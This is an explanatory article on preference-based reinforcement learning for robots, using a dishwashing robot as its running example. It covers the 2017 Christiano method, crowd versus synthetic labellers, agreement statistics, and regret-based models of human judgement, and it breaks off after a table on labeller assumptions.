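# Teaching robots through the judgements of people who do not program

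## What is a person asked, and how does a robot learn from the answer?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other program that acts, from a person's choices between examples of its behaviour. The person watches two short recordings, picks the better one, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A neural network learns to predict the choices, and the robot then practises until its behaviour scores well with that network. Because nobody has to write a formula for good work or move the robot's arm, non-experts can in principle do the teaching. Non-experts here are people without training in programming or robotics, though they may have years of experience with the task itself.

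A robot at a restaurant sink might have an arm, a gripper and a couple of cameras. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement from what its sensors register, and is now usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. As the robot acts, it receives a number called the reward at each moment, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. Unlike a video game, dishwashing has no built-in score that can serve as the reward, so somebody has to supply one.

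### Why nobody writes the formula

Suppose a programmer gives the robot one point for every plate on the rack. The easiest way to earn points is to rack the plates greasy. So the programmer adds a term for cleanliness, which requires detecting grease from camera pixels, and now the robot may scrub a single plate endlessly. The programmer then adds penalties for breakages, hot water and slowness, and has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a chipped glass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) raised the same problem about cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted. The problem is still current. For setting a table, *Freeform Preference Learning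 for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several considerations: the layout of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, including not pointing knives at them.

There is one case where the same team tried it both ways. In the blog post that accompanied the 2017 paper, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers describe spending two hours on a reward formula to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. The result was

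$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

where "effort" stands for a sum of motor commands multiplied by joint speeds. It worked, but by their own account the flip was a lot less elegant than the one they got from under an hour of choosing between clips. Anyone can see which of two backflips is better. Very few people could say why height should count 0.3. (The judges here were the researchers themselves, so the case shows that judging can beat formula-writing, and leaves open whether non-experts would have done as well.)

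An alternative to asking for judgements is to show the robot what to do. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, either directly or by steering the robot. For some machines nobody can produce a good one, and Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. This argument is weaker for dishwashing than for backflips, since people wash dishes all the time, but they do it with their hands. A worker who is quick and careful at the sink may be slow and clumsy when steering a two-fingered gripper, and still see at once that the gripper has missed the rim.

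### The loop before 2017

The idea that recognising good work takes less skill than producing it is older than the 2017 paper. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag considered swarms of small robots, where a person can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor take its place to demonstrate the task. Their robot performed a behaviour, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, the program fitted a scoring rule to the rankings, and the robot used the rule to find a new behaviour to show. The expert needed to know only which behaviour came nearer the goal. In *APRIL* (2012), the same three researchers had the program choose what to show next to save the expert's time. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues ordered the options by how much expertise they require. Attaching a reward to every situation requires the most,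 followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the robot's attempt, and ranking two attempts.

These experts had to watch whole performances. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), instead used pairs of short snippets that started from the same situation. However, their "expert" was a synthetic labeller, a program that had a target policy and chose the snippet that came closer to it.

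Christiano and colleagues say they follow Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's way of asking, but they worked at a larger scale. Akrour's problems had at most four degrees of freedom and scoring rules built on hand-coded features, while the 2017 simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom and neural networks did the scoring. Short clips made this scale practical, because the team could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, using less than ten times as much human time.

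### Three processes at once

Three things go on side by side in the 2017 method.

In those experiments, the policy acted in a physics simulator or an Atari game, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm kept adjusting it to collect more reward. The reward came from a second neural network, the reward model, which takes in what the robot observes and does at each moment and outputs a number. The policy and the reward model both start out random, so the robot moves aimlessly at first.

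Meanwhile, software records short clips of the robot's behaviour, each between one and two seconds long in 2017, and sends them to a person in pairs. The person answers with an arrow key: left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie, down for "can't tell". Each answer is called a comparison. The contractors who did most of this work were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. They also got a guide to each task. For one simulated walker, the guide put movement to the right first and used height to break ties. So the contractors applied a definition of "better" that the researchers had already chosen. A dishwashing worker could use their own knowledge only if the instructions allowed it.

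The third process refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far (for the Atari games, only the latest 3,000), and the policy then receives the improved scores.

In the first hour at the sink, the arm might wave about and happen to touch a plate in one clip. The judge picks that clip. After dozens of such choices, the reward model gives higher scores when the gripper is near crockery, and the policy gradually starts moving the arm towards the plates. The clips then show the arm gripping and dropping plates, and the judge starts choosing between clips on that basis.

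The reward model does most of the grading because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to grade in full. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. By OpenAI's count, the simulated robot went through about 70 hours of experience to learn a backflip, while the evaluator spent less than one hour giving feedback.

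With so few questions available, the choice of pairs matters. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the answers and averaged their scores. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent people those on which the models disagreed most. This made results worse on some tasks, although the idea is sensible in theory, and they call the method a crude approximation.

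### From a choice to a score

The person gives one answer about a whole clip, while the policy needs a number for every moment. The bridge between the two is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Add up the reward model's scores over each clip. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

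where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sums. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

In a made-up example, the scores sum to 2 for a clip in which the robot rinses a whole plate and to 1 for a clip in which it rinses only half. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, the predicted chance that the judge picks the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. This chance depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Because comparisons cannot determine the zero point, the 2017 team rescaled the scores to a fixed average and spread.

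Fitting the model means changing its scores until its predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons in the database:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu(1)\log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu(2)\log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ records the answer. If the judge picked clip 1, then $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0. In the example, picking the fully rinsed plate adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss, while picking the half-rinsed one adds about 1.31. Training then pushes the two sums apart in the first case and together in the second. The correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip the judge did not pick, so it is larger in the second case, where that probability is 0.73 rather than 0.27.

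A single answer does not show which moment in a clip led the person to choose it, so the model has to infer this from many overlapping comparisons. If people keep choosing clips with a firm grip, whatever else happens in them, the scores for gripping rise. A comparison gives information only about how its two clips differ, so two clips that both end in a clean plate teach the reward model nothing about cleanliness. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A person who prefers the path around the rug has ruled out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but has revealed nothing about the destination, because both paths reach it. A demonstration rules out more, since the person has in effect chosen that path over every other possible one.

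Another limit of the 2017 design is that, for the simulated robots, the reward model scored each moment only from what the robot observed and did at that moment. Such a score can miss the order of events, which matters at a sink, where the rinse should come after the soap. Torne and colleagues, working with real arms, keep the Bradley-Terry formula and the same loss but base each moment's score on everything up to and including that moment.

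### One answer in ten

Under the plain formula, a mistake becomes less likely as the gap between two clips grows, until it is practically impossible. But a person whose attention slips can press the wrong key however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, this lowers the prediction only slightly, from 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, which is 71%. The change matters more at the extremes, because the predicted probability can never rise above 95%.

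Suppose the sums are 10 and 0, and the judge picks the bad clip by mistake. Under the plain formula, this answer adds about 10 to the loss and changes the scores almost as much as any single answer can. With the 10% assumption, it adds about 3 and barely changes the scores, because training treats the answer as a slip.

The model assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, and the paper does not present this as a measured error rate. A person who answers at random still picks the better clip half the time, so the assumption amounts to about 5% wrong answers on easy pairs. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 10% rate of flipped labels, which would mean twice as many wrong answers.

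In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues instead assumed that people make errors only when two behaviours are close in quality, and had the program allow for uncertainty about how close. They then simulated users of varying competence. When the program was set to assume a user was less competent than they were, the user made more mistakes. This happened because the program learned more slowly and so kept showing pairs of poor attempts, which are hard to tell apart.

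### Ties and "can't tell"

The two remaining keys are "tie" and "can't tell". For a tie, the program stores the comparison with $\mu$ split evenly between the clips, which pulls the two sums towards each other. If judges keep calling a tie between clips that differ only in whether the plate goes in the left or right of the rack, the reward model learns that the side doesn't matter. If a judge presses "can't tell", the program discards the comparison. In the 2017 instructions for a pole-balancing task, two fallen poles are a tie, and a pole that has gone off the side of the screen is usually a "can't tell". At the sink, a judge would press "can't tell" when the robot's elbow hides the plate.

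Researchers have not settled on these four keys. In the human study for *PAWS* (2026), a recent training method, ten people had to choose between two clips and could not declare a tie. The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) could press the space bar for "equal", but the instructions discouraged it, and the screen showed each clip's true score to help with doubtful pairs. This makes answers decisive, but some may be based on the score rather than the video. Showing a score would also be impossible at a real sink, where there is no true score. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which uses comparisons to rank finished policies rather than train them, allows ties and asks for a written reason. It found that having to write a reason made people's answers more accurate.

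Forced choice may be reasonable with enough judges, because two equally good clips will each get about half the votes. With one judge and few answers, though, the choice between them is arbitrary but is stored as a real preference.

### Why not ask for a mark out of ten?

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for asking people to compare rather than score, and the reasons are not equally strong. The first is that people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. This is plausible, since someone might give a slightly wet plate a 7 one day and a 6 the next, but the paper reports it as the team's experience, not as the result of an experiment. Eight years later, Metz and colleagues still write that researchers *assume* comparisons are easier.

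The team did test the second reason, replacing people with a synthetic labeller that supplied either comparisons or the exact true score of each clip. On the simulated robots, reward models fitted to comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in size. That variation makes exact scores hard to predict, while a comparison needs only the order. On the Atari games, where the team had cut all rewards down to roughly plus or minus one, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

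More recent evidence makes the advantage of comparisons look smaller. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and trained on each across ten simulated environments. All six were broadly competitive, but scores attached to groups of similar situations generally gave the best results. However, the simulated ratings came from sorting true scores into ten bins, so they left out the tiredness and growing strictness that should make people's ratings less reliable over a shift. The case for comparisons rests mostly on people being more consistent when they compare than when they rate, which simulations of this kind can't test.

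A comparison reduces everything to one verdict, which is a problem when one clip is faster and the other safer. Short clips can also be hard to compare because one may show scrubbing and the other racking. (Wilson's pairs avoided this by starting from the same situation, but the 2017 pairs generally did not.) Torne and colleagues instead show people complete attempts and let them name the respects in which the attempts are comparable, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene, then choose separately for each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, they report a gain of 38 percentage points over methods that use a single overall preference or a bare record of success and failure. This seems the more natural question to ask about a job like dishwashing, where being quick conflicts with being careful.

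### Why the questions cannot all come first

Christiano and colleagues got bad results when they collected all the comparisons in one go, from a synthetic labeller, and fitted the reward model before the program practised. On Pong, the table-tennis video game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots without end. The method would otherwise be convenient, because a robot could be left to practise overnight once the reward model was fitted.

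The early clips had all come from a beginner. A reward model fitted to them can be quite accurate about the difference between missing the ball and returning it, yet contain almost no information about winning. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no judge has compared, where the model's scores are guesswork, but the algorithm still maximises them. For example, if judges saw a dishwashing robot only in its clumsy first hour, when the main difference between clips was whether it dropped the plate, the robot might learn to hold one plate securely under the tap indefinitely.

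The remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons. In the 2017 robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons were of attempts by the untrained policy. People made the rest during training, at a gradually falling rate, so they saw new mistakes as they appeared. Torne and colleagues think the kind of algorithm used in 2017 needs too much practice for a real arm, where every attempt takes time. Their method can instead work in rounds: the robot makes a batch of attempts, people compare them, and both networks train again before the next batch. The criterion for comparison can also change between rounds, from whether the plate reaches the rack to how gently it gets there. Whoever teaches the dishwashing robot therefore cannot do all the judging before training starts.

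## Can people who do not program tell which behaviour is better?

Asking people throughout training only helps if their answers are good, and at a real sink there are no known correct answers to check them against. Researchers therefore test human judges mostly on simulated tasks that already have a scoring formula. They hide the formula from the robot, train it once on people's comparisons and once on a synthetic labeller's, and then use the formula to see which training worked better. The synthetic labeller always picks the clip that scores higher under that same formula, so the test favours it. A robot trained on people's comparisons can score lower because the people judged badly or because they value something the formula leaves out.

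### Contractors against a synthetic labeller

Christiano and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. For each robot, they compared 700 human judgements with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones generated by a program. Depending on the task, the human judgements taught the robot about as much as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human judgements did as well as 5,500 synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. A human judgement was therefore usually worth somewhat less than a synthetic one.

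People did better in two cases. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, human answers clearly beat synthetic ones. On Enduro, a racing game, training on human answers even beat the team's standard algorithm, which trained on the game's real score. Early in training, a program rarely overtakes another car by luck, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Similarly, a program that counted clean plates would give the same score to an arm waving at the ceiling and an arm that almost grips a plate, while nearly anyone would pick the second.

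The program failed most clearly at Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks. It never learned from human answers how to finish the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

Each human curve comes from a single training run, while the synthetic curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so chance could account for some of the differences. Time was also short, so one of the researchers judged two of the eight robots, Reacher and Cheetah, and outsiders judged the other six.

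As with the backflip, the researchers did all the judging for the other new behaviours, such as running on one leg. This is a more serious gap in the evidence, because those tasks, like dishwashing, had no ready-made formula.

Some of the human shortfall may come from the contractors' uneven hours rather than their judgement, because their answers could bunch up in one stage of the robot's learning. The paper lists this as a possible cause on the Atari games, along with mistakes and inconsistency between contractors. It also attributes the irregular progress of one robot, Hopper, to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

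### The contractors' instructions

The researchers' definition of "better" affected the results. For Ant, the researchers, rather than the contractors, decided that standing mattered most for a robot starting to learn. They told the contractors to look first for a robot standing upright, then for height, and to use speed to the right as the tiebreaker. Christiano and colleagues credit this instruction for human judgements beating the formula on Ant. The formula also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

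Other instructions settled questions whose answers a viewer could hardly have guessed. In Reacher, where an arm has to bring its tip to a target, spending part of the clip near the target and part far from it counted as worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. In the Atari games, contractors had to ignore how many lives a player had left and how it had got into its situation. Without that instruction, a person would probably prefer a player with three lives to a player with one. If a clip began after the player had died, contractors were to treat it as average play. The synthetic labeller counts only the points earned within the clip, so these rules brought the human answers closer to the synthetic ones.

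The standard formulas for the robot tasks deduct points for large motor forces. The researchers removed this deduction because nobody can see a motor force in a video. That was reasonable, but it means that people were tested only on what they could see.

So the 2017 test shows that people without a background in the system can apply a ranked list of criteria to short clips, quickly and well enough to train a robot. It shows much less about whether they could have drawn up the list. At a sink, somebody has to decide whether a greasy plate is worse than a chipped one, and the contractors never faced a decision like that. They did get some acquaintance with the Atari games, since the instructions had them play each game for five minutes before judging it. (Whether years at a sink would help in the same way is a question for later.)

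### Crowds and objects

Later experiments used tasks involving objects. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), 109 non-experts in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers to train a robot in a simulated kitchen. Training on these answers worked better than training on synthetic ones with the same method. The paper's explanation, similar to the one for Enduro, is that the crowd's answers may have contained more information than the simple formula used to generate the synthetic ones.

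Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, trained two real robots using judgements from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers compared two situations and picked the one nearer the goal. A robot arm learned to push a bowl using 200 answers that 22 people gave over an hour. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room using 453 answers that 40 people gave over eight hours. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations. The same team reports that its method learned successfully from synthetic answers, Mechanical Turk workers and expert annotators.

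This is encouraging for kitchen robots, but wrong answers do less harm in this method than in the 2017 one. The answers only influence which intermediate situation the robot tries to reach next, and it then learns from wherever it ends up. A few wrong answers send it exploring in an unhelpful direction, whereas in the 2017 method they distort the score the robot is trying to maximise. The question was also about as easy as such questions get, because it is much easier to see whether a bowl is closer to its target than whether the robot has washed it properly.

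*Preference Transformer* (2023) argued that control tasks need high-quality answers from domain experts and that Mechanical Turk answers can be noisy, so it used its own researchers as judges. It left a test with a public crowd for later. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reported such a test on a standard set of simulated tasks, and crowd answers were competitive with synthetic ones in most environments.

### Fifty people for every pair

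The most thorough comparison is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). Its question matters because most researchers in this field never ask a person. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still describes using answers from a script to evaluate new methods as common practice.

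Metcalf and colleagues at Apple trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each task the robot practised for 500,000 steps. People judged pairs of clips in ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000. In each round the team sent 200 pairs to the crowd, and 50 people judged each one, choosing from the same four answers as the 2017 contractors. The majority answer became the label, and the team discarded pairs for which the majority could not tell. The reward model received 100 labelled pairs per round, or 1,000 in all. The team repeated the training ten times, whereas the 2017 study had only one run per task with human judgements.

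The judges were 2,033 people in 46 countries, who had to be able to read English. The platform kept them anonymous and the researchers had no biographical data, so nobody knows how many could program. Each judge gave 138 answers on average, although one gave 1,897.

Each score in the table is a fraction of what the robot achieved at the same stage when it trained directly on the formula. A score of 1 means that the comparisons worked as well as the formula.

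| Task | After the first round: people | After the first round: synthetic | After the last round: people | After the last round: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Early in training, people taught the robot better than the synthetic labeller did on all three tasks. Averaged over all rounds up to the last, the two sources were nearly equal (0.59 against 0.60 for standing, 0.56 against 0.54 for walking, 0.40 against 0.42 for running). The synthetic labeller then pulled ahead, slightly on running and by a lot on standing. The 1.01 for running is less impressive than it looks because it compares two robots that had barely started to learn.

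The first round allows the cleanest comparison. The robot had not yet received any information about its task, so the crowd and the synthetic labeller judged the same clips, and the crowd judged them three times, once for each task. Metcalf and colleagues found that the synthetic labeller never gave a tie, because two clips never had exactly the same score. People called many ties, which the researchers think helped. If the walker is thrashing about on the floor in both clips, one clip will still score slightly higher, and the synthetic labeller records that as a definite preference, so the reward model is trained on a meaningless difference.

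The late shortfall is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues say that as the clips come to resemble the target behaviour, they also come to resemble each other, until people can no longer see which is better even though the formula still scores them differently. This sounds right for two walkers that both stand and differ by a slight lean. But after the first round the human-taught and synthetic-taught robots were producing different clips, so the late results do not compare human and synthetic answers about the same clips. There were also no new answers for the last 310,000 steps, so each robot was practising against a fixed reward model, and the one built from human answers seems to have worked less well on behaviour that nobody had judged.

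The walking task also had an odd result, as the robot trained on human answers ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. The researchers had reused the 2017 walker instructions, which do not specify how the robot should step, so the crowd may simply have followed them.

### Agreement is not the same as being right

With 50 answers per pair, Metcalf and colleagues could also measure inter-rater agreement, meaning how far different judges give the same answer about the same clips. A raw percentage is misleading here, because two people who press keys at random will often match. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

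$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, agreeing 55% of the time gives a kappa of 0.1, and agreeing 72.5% of the time gives 0.45.

Metcalf and colleagues found those two values, with poor agreement of about 0.1 in the first round and moderate agreement of 0.45 in the last. So agreement was lowest when people were teaching best and highest just before their robot fell behind. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that late clips were too alike to judge, since people who can't see a difference should disagree with each other or call a tie. Ties became slightly rarer overall, and the paper suggests at one point that choosing had become easier.

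Of the three tasks, standing was the one on which people came to agree with each other most. It also had the largest late shortfall, and people's answers on it matched the synthetic labeller's least over the course of training. This looks more like a shared idea of good standing that differed from the formula's than like confusion, though the paper does not test this reading. *Residual Reward Models* describes the same thing in comparisons where most of its volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true score, even though the score was on the screen, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the formula or the viewer is right about what the robot should do.

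### What a vote can repair

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to ask several and take the majority answer. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Three judges reach the right answer if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

The same calculation gives 90% for five judges. For fifty it comes so close to 100% that the rest hardly matters.

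This calculation depends on the judges making their mistakes independently. In an invented example, the camera angle makes a greasy plate look clean in one pair out of ten, and every judge picks it. On the other nine pairs each judge is right 83% of the time, so the average is still 75%. A majority vote of three judges is now right 83% of the time and a vote of five 87%, and no number of judges can get past 90%. The votes on the greasy plate would be unanimous, so the agreement figures would not reveal the problem. The next section covers the causes of shared mistakes.

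In the first round of the Metcalf experiment, the majority answer of 50 people matched the synthetic labeller on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. If people had applied the formula and made only independent mistakes, a vote among 50 would have removed nearly all the mismatches. Some of the mismatches are ties, which the synthetic labeller never gives. The rest must come from a mistake or a different standard that many judges shared. Yet running, which had the lowest match, was also the task on which the crowd and the synthetic labeller trained the robot almost equally well, so a low match with the formula does not mean that the answers are useless.

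It might seem sensible to keep only the pairs on which people agree. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first round's answers, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs or the 100 with the lowest:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 on which people agreed most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
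| 100 on which people agreed least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst robots, as one would expect. But choosing the pairs with the highest agreement was also worse than choosing at random for standing and much worse for walking, and the small gain for running was within the normal variation between runs. (Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest groups shared 27 of them.)

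This is probably because people agree most on the easiest pairs. People judging a dishwashing robot would all prefer a plate placed in the rack to one broken on the floor, but they might disagree about whether a slow, thorough rinse is better than a quick one that leaves a few suds. A reward model trained only on pairs like the first learns little beyond not breaking plates.

Votes can also split because people want different things. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested its method on crowd-sourced answers and suggests that such answers may mix several distinct preferences, which methods designed for a single judge may fail to capture. If half the judges prefer speed and half prefer caution, a majority vote picks one arbitrarily, even though nobody has made a mistake. Voting makes sense when judges disagree because of slips of attention,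 but when they disagree about what the robot should do, whoever is responsible for the kitchen needs to decide.

### Rating whole attempts

More recent work reports far higher agreement than Metcalf and colleagues found. It uses the ratings to grade finished robots rather than train them, and the raters score complete attempts instead of comparing short clips.

*Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings of real robot arms doing jobs such as stacking bowls, cleaning tables and handing over plates. Ten people scored each of more than 6,000 attempts from 1 to 10. The paper calls them expert annotators but does not describe their expertise. The researchers measured the raters' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the attempts rather than from differences between raters.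 The correlation was 0.88 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

In *BOT-Scale*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 800 videos of a simulated arm from 1 to 5. The paper calls them annotators and does not give their background. One rater's scores correlated with another's at 0.82, and the intraclass correlation for the average of eight was 0.95. Using a standard formula, the paper estimates that a ninth rater would have improved reliability by only 0.003. The same formula, applied to the 0.82 correlation, gives a reliability of about 0.93 for three raters, so most of the benefit comes from the first few people.

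These figures are not on the same scale as Metcalf's kappa, and the raters had an easier job because more than a third of the attempts in each collection were failures. Raters can agree very well overall just by scoring failures low and successes high, even if they disagree about which success was neater. Xue and colleagues report a large effect of this kind for three existing automatic scorers, which correlated with the human ratings at 0.45 to 0.68 across all the videos but at no more than 0.22 among the successful attempts.

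Liu and colleagues also told their raters whether each attempt had succeeded. In doubtful cases, the raters had to consider success first and then adjust for smoothness, collisions and efficiency. Some of the agreement therefore came from the instructions, as in 2017. Knowing the outcome does not explain all of it, because success or failure alone correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.53.

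Raters can also agree about the quality of successful attempts if the rules are specific enough. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), domain experts sorted 908 successful attempts into high, medium and low quality, with a kappa of 0.85. The researchers had fixed the definitions with robotics experts beforehand. For example, when the task was to move one object near another, a medium-quality attempt could include at most one collision or one drop. Agreement was probably high because applying such rules is closer to counting than to judging.

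A restaurant could write similar rules for its own sink, such as limits on how many times the gripper may drop a plate or knock the tap. Non-experts could probably apply them consistently, although none of the three studies describes its raters as non-experts. The best available figures for an open crowd comparing short clips are still the 0.1 to 0.45 that Metcalf and colleagues measured.

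## What mistakes do human judges share?

A majority vote doesn't remove errors that most judges make, and some of these occur even when the clip shows everything relevant. Judges overlook details that don't stand out, and they may misjudge how capable the robot is. They also consider what will happen after the clip ends. This isn't a mistake, but the standard formula doesn't account for it, so the robot can learn the wrong thing from their answers.

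### Four plates now or ten in the end

The 2017 method assumes that people tend to pick the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. This sum excludes any rewards that the clip makes possible or impossible later.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge clips by partial return, the total points gained or lost within a clip. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip stops, so it has lost no points. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall, which loses points. The first clip has the higher partial return, but they suspect most readers would prefer the second.

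They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that perfect behaviour could still collect from that moment on. A clip without a single bad decision has a regret of zero. The probability formula stays the same, except that negative regret replaces the sum of the rewards.

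Suppose a robot earns one point for each plate it racks, and two clips each start with a rack that has room for ten more plates. In clip A, the robot quickly racks four but leans them so badly that only three more will fit. In clip B, it racks two neatly and leaves room for the other eight.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Plates racked (partial return) | 4 | 2 |
| Plates still possible | 3 | 8 |
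| Regret | 10 − (4 + 3) = 3 | 10 − (2 + 8) = 0 |
| Chance that the judge picks it, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Chance that the judge picks it, by regret | 5% | 95% |

Anyone who has loaded a rack will probably pick B. To fit that choice, a reward model built on partial return has to score two plates above four, and it might do so by rewarding slow movement.

When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues define regret to exclude it. If the robot tosses a glass into the rack and the glass happens to survive, the partial return is high, but the toss was still a bad decision.

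To test the two models on people, they taught workers on Mechanical Turk a simple game in which a van crosses a grid. Each move loses a point or two, reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Regret predicted people's comparisons of short routes better than partial return did, and training on the same comparisons with the regret formula also produced better policies. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) later used similar games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the wider family of methods that includes this one.) In each of four groups who got no special guidance, always picking the clip with less regret matched more of people's answers (56% to 73%) than always picking the one with the higher partial return (49% to 60%). Regret still failed to predict at least a quarter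 of the answers in every group.

The direct remedy is to train with the regret formula. This takes more computation, because $V^*$ depends on the rewards the program is learning, and the program has to estimate it again whenever they change. Another remedy is to show complete attempts, as Torne and colleagues do. Knox and colleagues point out that, if luck plays no part, the two models agree when both clips start from the same situation and run until the task is over, because no later steps remain to be anticipated.

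Training can still work when the program uses the wrong formula. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and several of the same colleagues studied the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarise the result, the reward model then scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. A robot can do well with these scores because the best action always gets the highest.

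Partial return has another weakness, because comparisons can't fix the zero point of the scores. Suppose a robot loses one point per second until the rack is full. If a programmer adds two points to every second, it gains one point per second instead. Under partial return, both versions predict the same answers about clips of equal length, but the first makes the robot hurry and the second makes it stall for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that regret doesn't have this ambiguity, because the change turns stalling from a bad decision into a good one and so changes the predicted answers. Many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, avoid the problem by making every attempt last equally long, but that's awkward for a job that should end when the dishes are done.

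### What the judge thinks the robot can do

The regret formula assumes perfect behaviour after the clip ends. In the plate example, B is the better clip only if the robot can rack the other eight plates. If it will drop three of every four, B leads to 2 + 2 = 4 racked plates and A to 4 + 0.75 = 4.75, so a judge who knows how often the robot drops plates should pick A.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the formula by replacing perfect behaviour with the behaviour the judge expects from the robot. Its example is a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road well away from it. A judge who expects flawless driving prefers the short road. If the trained car then copies that route imperfectly, or drives badly from the point where the clip ended, it goes over the edge. For a car that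 really is flawless, the long road would be needlessly cautious.

They tested the consequences in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliff squares, using a synthetic labeller. The trained program had a fixed chance of making a random move, and the labeller was set to assume a value for that chance, which could be wrong. The scores are averages, and higher is better.

| True chance of a random move | Labeller assumes a perfect program | Labeller assumes the true chance |
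|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

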